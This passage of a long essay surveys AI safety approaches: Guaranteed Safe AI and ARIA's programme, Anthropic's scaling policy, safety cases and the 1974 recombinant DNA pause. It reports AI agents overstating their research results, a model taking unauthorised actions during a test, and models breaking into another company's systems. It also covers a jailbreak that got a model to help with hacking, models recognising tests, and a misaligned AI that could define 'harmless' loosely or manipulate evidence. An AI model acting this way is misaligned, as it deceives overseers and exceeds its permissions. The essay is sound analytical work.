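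Levels 0 and 5 both lack a world model. At level 0 the developers rely on unwritten assumptions about the world, while at level 5 they need none because the specification does not depend on what the world is like. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an example of level 5. Researchers trained a neural network to add numbers, and a fully automated tool converted what it had learned into ordinary code. They then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those that were not in the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example, but it shows how interpretability can lead to a proof when the whole algorithm is small enough to extract.

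Among verifiers, the important step is from level 7 to level 8. Below level 8, a search that has found no failures might have missed many. From level 8 upwards, developers know how much they have not covered, and Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need at least level 8. Level 10 is rarely necessary for a formal proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof far too long for anyone to read, and people need to trust only that program.

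Developers can mix levels within one system, for example by modelling the sensors strictly and the people nearby more loosely. But a strict model of one part cannot make up for a loose model of another. If a verifier proves that an AI is safe inside a black-box simulator, the proof holds in the real world only to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

Dalrymple and colleagues call for an "anytime" portfolio that runs from ordinary tests to the most ambitious proofs. Some narrow results could come early, such as computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. These would be useful even if the larger project failed. Like readiness levels, the lists do not show how long each step will take.

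### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding an attempt to put the framework into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page lists a budget of £59 million. Work began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027.

Dalrymple, the programme's first director, launched it with three parts. Mathematicians and programmers would build languages and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs. A machine-learning team would develop AI that could use these tools. Other teams would try the results on physical systems such as power grids and supply chains. ARIA hoped that working examples would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

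The machine-learning part never started in earnest, because ARIA cancelled the competition for it shortly before applications closed. ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit, and it funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals. The winner would have worked from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027, according to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than expected. This made a special team much less valuable, because general-purpose models would probably soon acquire many of the same skills. Dalrymple also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have won.

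ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. It then dropped a planned second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, though the first-round projects continued. ARIA had hoped to offer a much safer way of deploying AI than general-purpose chat. It now says rapid progress has disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available.

Dalrymple became an adviser and Nora Ammann took over as director. *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann's revised thesis for the programme, gives another reason for the change, which is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore now aims to make society more resilient. Its tools include a common mathematical language for describing very different systems, and a database in which many AI agents can work on proofs at once. Other teams study how people can review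 what the agents produce, and who should decide which risks are acceptable.

The new focus has a good precedent in HACMS, an earlier programme in which the US defence research agency DARPA showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. But the effort of writing proofs grew quickly with the size of the software. ARIA is betting that AI can do most of that work. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

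This is a sensible response to shorter timelines, since software gives quick feedback and better security would help against both human and AI attackers. But it also changes the kind of protection the programme can offer, because a gatekeeper limits what a powerful AI can do, while a verified firewall protects one target and leaves the AI free to act elsewhere. ARIA has kept the mathematics that a gatekeeper would need but has stopped trying to show within the programme that frontier AI can work safely behind one.

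The largest results are still to come. One first-round team interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers, built mathematical models of their work, and is now testing applications with companies. In September 2026, with little more than a year of the programme left, ARIA was still inviting new cybersecurity teams to apply on its *Funded projects* page.

### The gap between the model and the world

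Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete sets of rules that a proof needs. Even with such rules, he argues, software would rarely have accurate enough data about initial conditions. In his example, engineers had a guarantee that the Perseverance Mars lander's software would run as designed, but no proof that it would land.

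Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be sound, meaning that everything it states is true, without being exact. The model of the water tank does not predict how much water the town will use, but the proof still works because it covers every amount in the range.

That reply is right about the tank, but a sound model can also be too cautious to be useful. If the engineers allow for unlimited rain, their model is sound, but no way of running the pump can satisfy the specification. The difficulty is finding a range of rainfall that covers what will actually fall but is narrow enough for the pump to meet the specification.

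Biology is a hard case for this approach. Ammann suggests guaranteeing that a virus cannot infect people by modelling how each of its proteins interacts with every protein on the surface of human cells. This method would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proofs about biology would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Researchers do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does, so they could not be sure that a list of dangerous interactions was complete.

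Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. But the AI's own model might be a black box that nobody can audit, which is only level 1 on their list. A guarantee also requires broader predictions than an attack does, because it has to cover every plan the AI might try, not just one that works.

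The guarantee for the tank holds only while its assumptions do, and the operators can use a monitor that detects rain to know when to stop relying on it. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* misreads the proposal in saying that monitoring a system after release is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

### What nobody knows how to specify

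The water tank needed a one-line specification. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, the developers would have to define harm, and whether advice is harmful can depend on almost anything about the person who takes it. If they instead chose something easier to measure, such as whether a panel of doctors would object, an AI that searches hard for answers that pass may find ones that still hurt someone.

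Ammann replies that developers often need to specify much less than safety in general. They can pair the advanced AI with a simple backup controller and prove only that the backup could still rescue the system over the next few steps. The backup takes over if the AI is about to make rescue impossible. This also answers the objection that proofs can cover only short periods, because each proof needs to cover only those few steps. Someone still has to define which states count as rescued, which is hard for a conversation, though easy for a tank.

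Ammann agrees that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots. It works best where the science is solid and small errors do not grow quickly, as in managing a power grid. Many separate applications could still protect a large part of the economy.

The harder case is an AI that can manipulate the people who read its answers. Ammann would ask it only questions with a single correct answer, and have the verifier prove both that the answer is correct and that no other exists. If someone asks for the prime factors of 91 in ascending order, the AI can only reply "7 and 13" or decline, so it can't hide a message in its answer as it could in an essay.

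A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks what fraction of economically valuable work has this form, which matters because companies will want AI for the rest as well. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because a developer that did this instead of building general-purpose AI would be uncompetitive. Guaranteed Safe AI therefore has its best prospects where people already demand high reliability, and much weaker ones for the general-purpose agents that Google DeepMind's plan and Anthropic's training methods are meant to make safe.

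### Whether the proofs will arrive in time

Dickson accepts that better AI will help with proofs. But the greatest difficulties come earlier, when people write the world model and the specification. If they need superintelligence to do that, he argues, the method will arrive too late to protect anyone from superintelligence.

Ammann expects much weaker AI to be enough. An assistant could suggest parts of a world model, or describe a situation that the specification permits but its author would hate, such as the dry water tank. People would still audit the result. As evidence of progress, Ammann notes that AI systems went from solving 26% of the problems on one formal mathematics benchmark to 63% within a year.

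By late 2026 AI had gone far beyond that benchmark. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best solution to many problems. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Its models went on to prove the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) reports that the models found this proof on 18 October and that the Lean version was ready the next day.

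ARIA's decision not to pay for a specialised proving team now looks correct. These results also remove much of the worry that verification would take too much expert labour, at least where the problem already has a precise mathematical form. They do not resolve Dickson's objection, because Dickson never doubted that AI would get better at proofs. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the risk lies in the assumptions and specifications that people give the prover. Ammann makes the same point in ARIA's revised thesis, and the programme therefore funds better ways to review those assumptions and specifications.

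### Unfinished theory when time is short

The same results are relevant to research much further from use, such as agent foundations, the mathematical study of how ideal agents would reason and choose. Starting such work might seem pointless if powerful AI is a few years away and the theory needs decades.

Vladimir Nesov disagrees in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025). AIs that do research may be able to continue work that people leave unfinished. Even a hopelessly incomplete agenda would let people direct these AIs to a promising problem, whereas without one they would have to rely more on the AIs' judgement about what to study. Nesov thinks this holds even for theories that people alone could not make practical for decades, and even if long timelines are very unlikely.

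Other people doubt that AI could shorten those decades enough, because this kind of theory needs serial time. Suppose a theory needs 30 years of serial work, and AIs capable of doing it appear 2 years before the danger does. They would have to think 15 times as fast as people to finish in time. If people first spend 3 years on the theory, the AIs would still have to think 13.5 times as fast. Because this head start makes so little difference to whether the AIs finish, Nesov's argument depends on its other benefit, that people can point the AIs in a better direction.

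That benefit is real only if the research direction is good. In a reply to Nesov, one commenter estimates that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful, because each hour spent on it could have gone to work on existing models or to policy. If the theory is wrong, handing it to AI researchers could also entrench the mistake. The commenter adds that theorists have an obvious motive to believe their work will still matter.

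Another commenter doubts that the work would ever resume, because companies own most of the compute and may not use it on a theory their leaders do not respect. On this view, theorists should try to make their work credible to those leaders. Others answer that researchers outside the companies can use publicly available models, as they do now. That option would fail if companies stopped selling access to their best models or kept most of their compute for themselves.

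One critic of Nesov expects the AIs doing the research to be misaligned. This is a smaller problem for proofs, because a proof checker returns the same result whoever wrote the proof. It is a serious problem for definitions, because a misaligned AI could propose a definition of "harmless" that leaves out the harm it intends, then give a valid proof that it meets that definition.

### Proving a theorem and finding the right one

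AI systems did much worse in 2026 when they had to decide for themselves what to try. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI. Researchers chose a recent training method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes, and asked AI agents that had never seen the method to invent something as good. The agents could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. The best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents also overstated their results in their write-ups.

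Kirgis and colleagues tried a broader test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of compute, then asked the papers' own authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most earlier tests could not have revealed this weakness because they used narrow tasks in which success is easy to verify.

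The evidence is thin because the first test covered only one training method and the second only two papers. Both tests were about machine learning, where ideas have to work in experiments, and an agent that does poorly there might do better at pure theory. Models are also improving fast. Two newer ones did better on Epoch AI's task, though they already had information about the human method and still did not fully match it.

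AI can invent as well as calculate. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that OpenAI's proof contains a completely new construction. But people had already stated the conjecture precisely, and the models could check whether an idea helped to prove it, whereas in open-ended research the agent has to choose the question and judge for itself whether the answer is any good.

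Safety theory needs both abilities. In the 2026 safety case for Scientist AI, the proof of the main result is short, and a modern prover would have saved little time. The hard part was finding consequence invariance, a condition on training that people might be able to meet and that has some bearing on hidden goals. A proof checker cannot verify that this is the right condition, just as it would not have detected that the water tank's specification allowed the town to run out of water.

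Nesov's argument is therefore strongest for theory that is nearly precise. If researchers leave behind exact definitions and a list of conjectures, AI may be able to settle the conjectures in days, and people will quickly learn which ideas fail. One commenter's advice to postpone work that needs a lot of engineering also looks sound, since the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study could already do the engineering. Nesov's argument is much weaker for a field that still lacks its basic concepts, because an AI that continued such work would have to exercise the judgement that Nesov hoped people could provide in advance.

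Theorists who expect to have little time should therefore turn their intuitions into statements that someone could prove or refute, even if they don't know how to do so themselves. Those who work on Guaranteed Safe AI should work more on world models and specifications than on provers. A slowdown would help most with these same tasks, because finding the right statement still requires people to think through one step after another, while proving it may now take an afternoon.

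## Development conditional on safeguards: Anthropic's scaling policy and safety cases

The research agendas described so far try to get safety methods ready before AI becomes dangerous. A developer can also hold back its AI until the methods are ready. It then trains or releases a more capable model only once it has safeguards that match the model's capabilities.

A responsible scaling policy is a company's written version of this rule. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines it as specifying what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve. In Carlsmith's terms, the policy should keep a developer's frontier inside its safety range.

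The rule has an advantage over a fixed-length pause because the wait lasts only as long as the safety work does. But it depends on someone judging whether the safeguards are adequate, and on the company keeping its promise when waiting is expensive.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the last. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to put the next level's safeguards in place. The policy covered only catastrophes, such as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths (Anthropic, 2023).

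In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The table shows how the commitment changed, including the exceptions, which Williams and Freund trace from version to version in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

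| Versions | If safeguards are not ready | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause training or delay release | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Do not train or deploy the model | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | No general promise to stop; delay in two situations that depend on competitors | In one of the two, the delay can end when Anthropic loses its lead |

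Anthropic had also not yet written its ASL-4 safeguards when it published the first version, and it warned that they might require solving open research problems, such as using interpretability to show that a model is unlikely to do something catastrophic. Building the most capable models could therefore have depended on developing a principled method first, but Anthropic rewrote the policy before it reached that point.

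Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, has replied to critics that the policy did specify the ASL-4 thresholds and that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 against them before release. He is right about the thresholds, but the safeguards needed for a model that crossed them remained largely undefined.

Even the early levels were hard to apply exactly. In its review of the first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy required. Version 2.0 dropped that figure because the science of evaluation was not advanced enough to make such confident predictions. This gap is serious because a developer that wants to stop before training a dangerous model has to predict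 what the next model will be able to do.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

In May 2025, the summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards kept the risks acceptable. The February 2026 rewrite removed that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It states of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

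Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while the rest continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and one company may be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

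Anthropic (2026) gives the further reason that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial, which Anthropic supported, also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Slower development would help because a study could finish while the model it examined was still the newest.

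Version 3.4 of Anthropic's scaling policy, which took effect in July 2026, still commits the company to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only while it keeps a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs.

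Neither commitment covers a close race against one careless rival, when the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases but does not promise to.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research centre GovAI, at first disliked the change. Breaking a promise to pause damages a company's reputation, but publishing a report that admits high risk and then releasing the model anyway will attract less attention. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the regular risk reports that Anthropic introduced alongside it.

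They came to prefer the new version because they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and because the old exception would have given it an incentive to argue that its models added little to the overall risk, even if they added a lot. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also welcomes the honesty, but concludes that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and now relies on arguments it finds reasonable.

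The old promise had practical value even if Anthropic would never have paused. The company credits it with forcing the development of better classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic now sets non-binding public goals instead. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one of these goals almost three months early, in October 2026, by finishing an automated system for finding ways round its safeguards. This is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a late safeguard were holding up a profitable launch.

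### The Mythos and Fable releases

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. It gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. By June it had added about 150 more organisations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

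On 9 June, about two months after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It had similar capabilities to Mythos Preview, plus safeguards against biological and cyber misuse. A version without the strict safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, went only to a small number of trusted organisations. Anthropic therefore made the general release of this level of capability conditional on safeguards.

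On 12 June Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to block all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable. To comply, it suspended the model for every customer. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way to bypass the model's safeguards, that got it to help with hacking. Anthropic replied that probably no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that Fable's safeguards were substantially more effective than any earlier ones.

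Both claims may be true, but they do not settle whether the release was safe. As the Center for AI Safety points out, Anthropic had judged the same model without safeguards too dangerous to release, so its case for Fable depended on the safeguards working. By November 2026, after the suspension, the public could use a successor, Claude Fable 5.2.

The delay also gave the first selected organisations about two months to repair their software before the public could use a model of similar ability. Organisations that joined later had less time. AI can search many programs for flaws in parallel, but a flaw remains until someone writes, tests and installs a repair, so the value of the delay depended on how quickly people could do that.

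Anthropic chose to make the most prominent staged release of 2026, and its scaling policy did not require it. The February rewrite of the policy has no threshold for hacking ability, and Williams and Freund note that it removed even the old policy's references to cyber operations.

Fortune (2026) reports that later in the year Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old job. In November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model to January, according to Rojas's *Anthropic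 delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

Anthropic also held back the general release of new models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". As in the original policy, readiness determines the date, but Anthropic can now decide case by case whether to apply that principle.

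### A threshold that does not require a stop

In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic can meet this threshold by, among other ways, observing or expecting AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. For example, if developers use 3 times as much compute in a normal year and their methods become 3 times as efficient, the combined gain is 9-fold. At twice that rate, one year would bring two years of progress, an 81-fold gain.

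*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how close the judgement was. In August Anthropic reported an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR, which reviewed the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures and thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic based its later decision on what it expected from future models, but it has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check them.

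At this threshold the policy commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and risk reports with outside review, but it does not commit the company to stop. The two promises to delay do not clearly apply either, since OpenAI and Google have models of similar ability and nobody has shown that all the leading companies can contain the risk. The previous policy had an easier threshold in the same area, which would have required an "affirmative case" that Anthropic had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

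### Safety cases

An affirmative case is a kind of safety case, and the current policy recommends that the whole industry produce something similar, which it calls a "strong argument". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, list three arguments that safety cases for frontier AI typically rely on. Suppose a company wants to show that an AI agent which writes its code will not sabotage the training of the next model:

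- **Inability:** the agent fails even when testers tell it to attempt sabotage.
- **Control:** monitors and code reviewers would catch an attempt before it did any damage.
- **Alignment:** the agent is unlikely to try.

The inability argument is the easiest to make, but it may not hold for a more capable model. In its policy, Anthropic expects companies to begin with this argument and add the others as the risk becomes harder to rule out. But the evidence for the other arguments is also getting weaker, because models have become harder to monitor through their written reasoning and more often recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic also warns in the policy that once AI does much of the research behind a safety case, reviewers must consider whether the AI has manipulated the evidence.

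Some people want to make safety cases binding. Under safety-case-based pacing, a company would have to convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control before deploying it. If the auditors rejected the argument, the company would have to stop development until it addressed their concerns. This would take the decision to wait away from the company, which loses money by waiting.

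### Westover's objections

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that this rule would take effect too late, because someone could steal a dangerous model, or the methods for building one, before the company deployed it. Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. A company that accepts the disadvantages of slowing down now also shows rivals that it is serious, while a promise to stop later does little to persuade them.

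Two incidents in summer 2026 support the point about timing. Mythos 5 took its unauthorised actions during a test, and OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. A rule that applied only to public releases would not have prevented either one. A stricter rule could require a safety case before training or internal use, which would answer part of the objection. Anthropic's recommended argument already covers theft of a finished model, but not theft of the research ideas behind it.

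Westover's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while companies pressed them to approve. Westover expects dangerous models to pass anyway, "but now with a stamp of approval". Without a clear standard to apply, regulators might also favour some companies over others.

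If nobody can make a convincing safety case, auditors who took the rule literally would have to reject every sufficiently capable model until the science improved. Westover lists an overlong pause, which could let an adversary build powerful AI first, as a lesser concern. Depending on how they treat uncertainty, auditors working with the same weak science could therefore approve models without real scrutiny or halt development for many years.

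Stelling and colleagues found little in companies' existing policies that would help auditors decide. Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, they scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54%, so most could improve a lot by copying practices others already use.

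Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as a pause. The scores measure what companies have written down, not how they behave, and industries with decades of practice set a high standard. Still, an auditor cannot judge whether a safety case shows acceptable risk until someone has defined how much risk is acceptable.

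AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives an example of a numerical limit that would require each company to keep the risk of existential catastrophe it causes below 1% per month. Over a year, that would allow a risk of about 11%. A monthly risk of 0.1% would amount to about 1.2% a year, but present methods could not reliably tell a company at that level from one at 1% a month.

### The case for risk-based conditions

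Hubinger defended scaling policies soon after Anthropic introduced them. He welcomed public pressure for a pause but thought pause advocates lacked a coherent policy, and he saw scaling policies as a concrete first step. Under such a policy, a developer could scale up only while its models passed safety evaluations, so everyone would know what should trigger a pause and what would end it.

Hubinger acknowledged that his account of how this could go well assumed that researchers would solve the problem of evaluating a model's safety by understanding how it works. He defended this by saying that every hopeful plan depended on something nobody yet knew how to do. That was a fair reply to critics who had no better plan, but nobody has solved the evaluation problem yet, and Anthropic's interpretability team has since turned to more immediate work. The conditions for ending a pause are therefore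 much less clear than Hubinger hoped.

An advantage of risk-based conditions is that they reward developers for making their technology safer. According to Johnson, this is why Amodei, who has proposed legislation on the subject, prefers blocking unsafe training to limiting compute. Under a compute limit, a company with excellent safeguards has to wait as long as one with none.

Other proposals try to make the conditions take effect earlier. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes giving independent forecasting models access to every frontier company's code and research notes. The models would estimate the chance of specific disasters up to 12 months ahead, and regulation would begin once the estimated risk was high enough, without waiting for a dangerous capability to appear in tests. This would allow development to be slowed well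 before a disaster, but only if the forecasts were good, and forecasts of unprecedented disasters have almost no track record. The think tank IFP would instead set thresholds for automated AI research. Companies that crossed one would have incentives to move resources into applications or into making the research safer.

Westover accepts that risk assessment should help set the pace. The AI Futures Project, which published Westover's essay, says its best guess at the ideal system is a risk limit enforced by outside assessors. They object mostly to starting with it. Westover would first restrict the use of new models or compute for AI research, then use the time gained to develop the science of risk assessment. That order makes sense if the science will take years, because a crude limit can take effect before anyone knows how to judge a safety case.

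Anthropic has partly accepted that conditions on deployment are not enough. In its October 2026 roadmap, it says such policies may also need to address the pace of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a framework for this by mid-January 2027.

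## The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research

Anthropic's delays in 2026 involved one company, but scientists have also slowed a whole field while they looked for safeguards. In July 1974 a group of American molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a technique that joins DNA from different organisms. The pause lasted just over seven months, and strict rules then governed the work for several years. Researchers now know much more about how dangerous the experiments were, so they can check what the slowdown achieved.

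### The letter

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught Mertz on a summer course, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people. Mertz gave up the project, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025). Berg later agreed to postpone the experiment.

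Other laboratories could soon do similar work. In 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to copy animal DNA in bacteria. Scientists wrote to ask for the plasmids, small loops of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of them planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

Berg's committee responded with a public letter. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

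- making plasmids that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to produce toxins
- joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses.

They asked scientists to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international conference early the next year. They acknowledged that their concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

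The request was narrow and was due to be reconsidered at the conference. Its 11 signatories included Boyer and Cohen, who were leading the research, whereas most signatories of the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training did not train frontier models. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that scientists universally observed the moratorium, although many protested.

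### The Asilomar conference

About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives a detailed account of the meeting. Fredrickson became director of NIH a few months after the meeting and oversaw the rules that followed.

The participants disagreed about which experiments were dangerous, and specialists in each area worried that outsiders would restrict that area most. On the third evening, lawyers warned them about legal liability and government regulation. Fredrickson thinks the warnings made them more determined to show that scientists could finish what they had begun. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly to end the pause and resume work with safeguards. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed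 the 1974 letter.

In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They described four levels of containment and expected to revise them as knowledge improved. Some experiments remained off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

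NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for research with federal funding.

### Two kinds of containment

NIH issued full guidelines in mid-1976. They combined physical and biological barriers (Talbot, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, 1983).

| Physical level | Main protection |
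|---|---|
| P1 | The normal practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air that flows inwards through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through glove ports |

Biological containment means using organisms that are unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The lowest level, EK1, allowed approved plasmids or viruses in K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had used for decades. EK2 and EK3 required weaker strains and evidence of how poorly they survived.

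The guidelines specified a level of physical and biological containment for each kind of experiment, and a better biological barrier could make up for a weaker physical one. Under the Asilomar statement, for example, experiments with certain purified pieces of virus DNA needed a moderate-risk laboratory at first, but could move to a low-risk one when safer strains became available. This gave researchers a practical reason to develop those strains. Anthropic's early AI Safety Levels similarly added protection as the danger increased.

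### The strain built to die

At Asilomar the geneticist Roy Curtiss proposed a version of *E. coli* that would quickly die if it escaped, and volunteered to make it, according to Time's *Making a Safer Microbe*. The resulting strain, chi-1776, needed several nutrients to grow, including diaminopimelic acid, which it uses to build its cell wall. Ultraviolet light, detergents and the bile salts in the gut also killed it easily.

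It is unclear exactly how long the strain took to build, but Curtiss's patent, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, dates back to an application of 27 September 1976, so it took at most 19 months from the conference. By August 1977, NIH had certified the strain for EK2 experiments and the drug company Abbott planned to use it (Fornell, 1977, *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*). If scientists had extended the moratorium until the strain existed, it could have lasted up to 26 months instead of seven.

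Wells, Johnson and Kan (1978), in *Inability of debilitated Escherichia coli χ1776 to colonise germ-free rodents*, tried to establish the strain in the guts of rats and mice that had no bacteria of their own. χ1776 had an unusually good chance of surviving there, because it would have faced no competition and the animals had underdeveloped immune systems. Every attempt failed, and the researchers could not grow live bacteria from the animals' faeces or tissue for up to two months afterwards.

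One barrier, the strain's sensitivity to bile salts, turned out to be less reliable than its designer had thought. Curtiss had estimated that between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion cells would regain resistance. A culture of 100 billion cells would then contain 100 to 10,000 resistant ones, which is why the strain needed several independent weaknesses. But *Bile salt sensitivity of Escherichia coli χ1776* (Hunter, Ellwood and Atkinson, 1978) found that the sensitivity could also vary without a new mutation, so an estimate based on mutations alone could be too optimistic. This does not contradict the animal tests, since the strain had other weaknesses, but it shows why researchers had to test each barrier as well as design it.

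Chi-1776 worked as a safeguard, but its weaknesses also made it awkward to grow in the laboratory. It was most useful in the few years when researchers still thought they needed it. By 1983, Talbot reports, most recombinant DNA experiments used K-12 at the lowest level of biological containment.

### Testing the feared hazards

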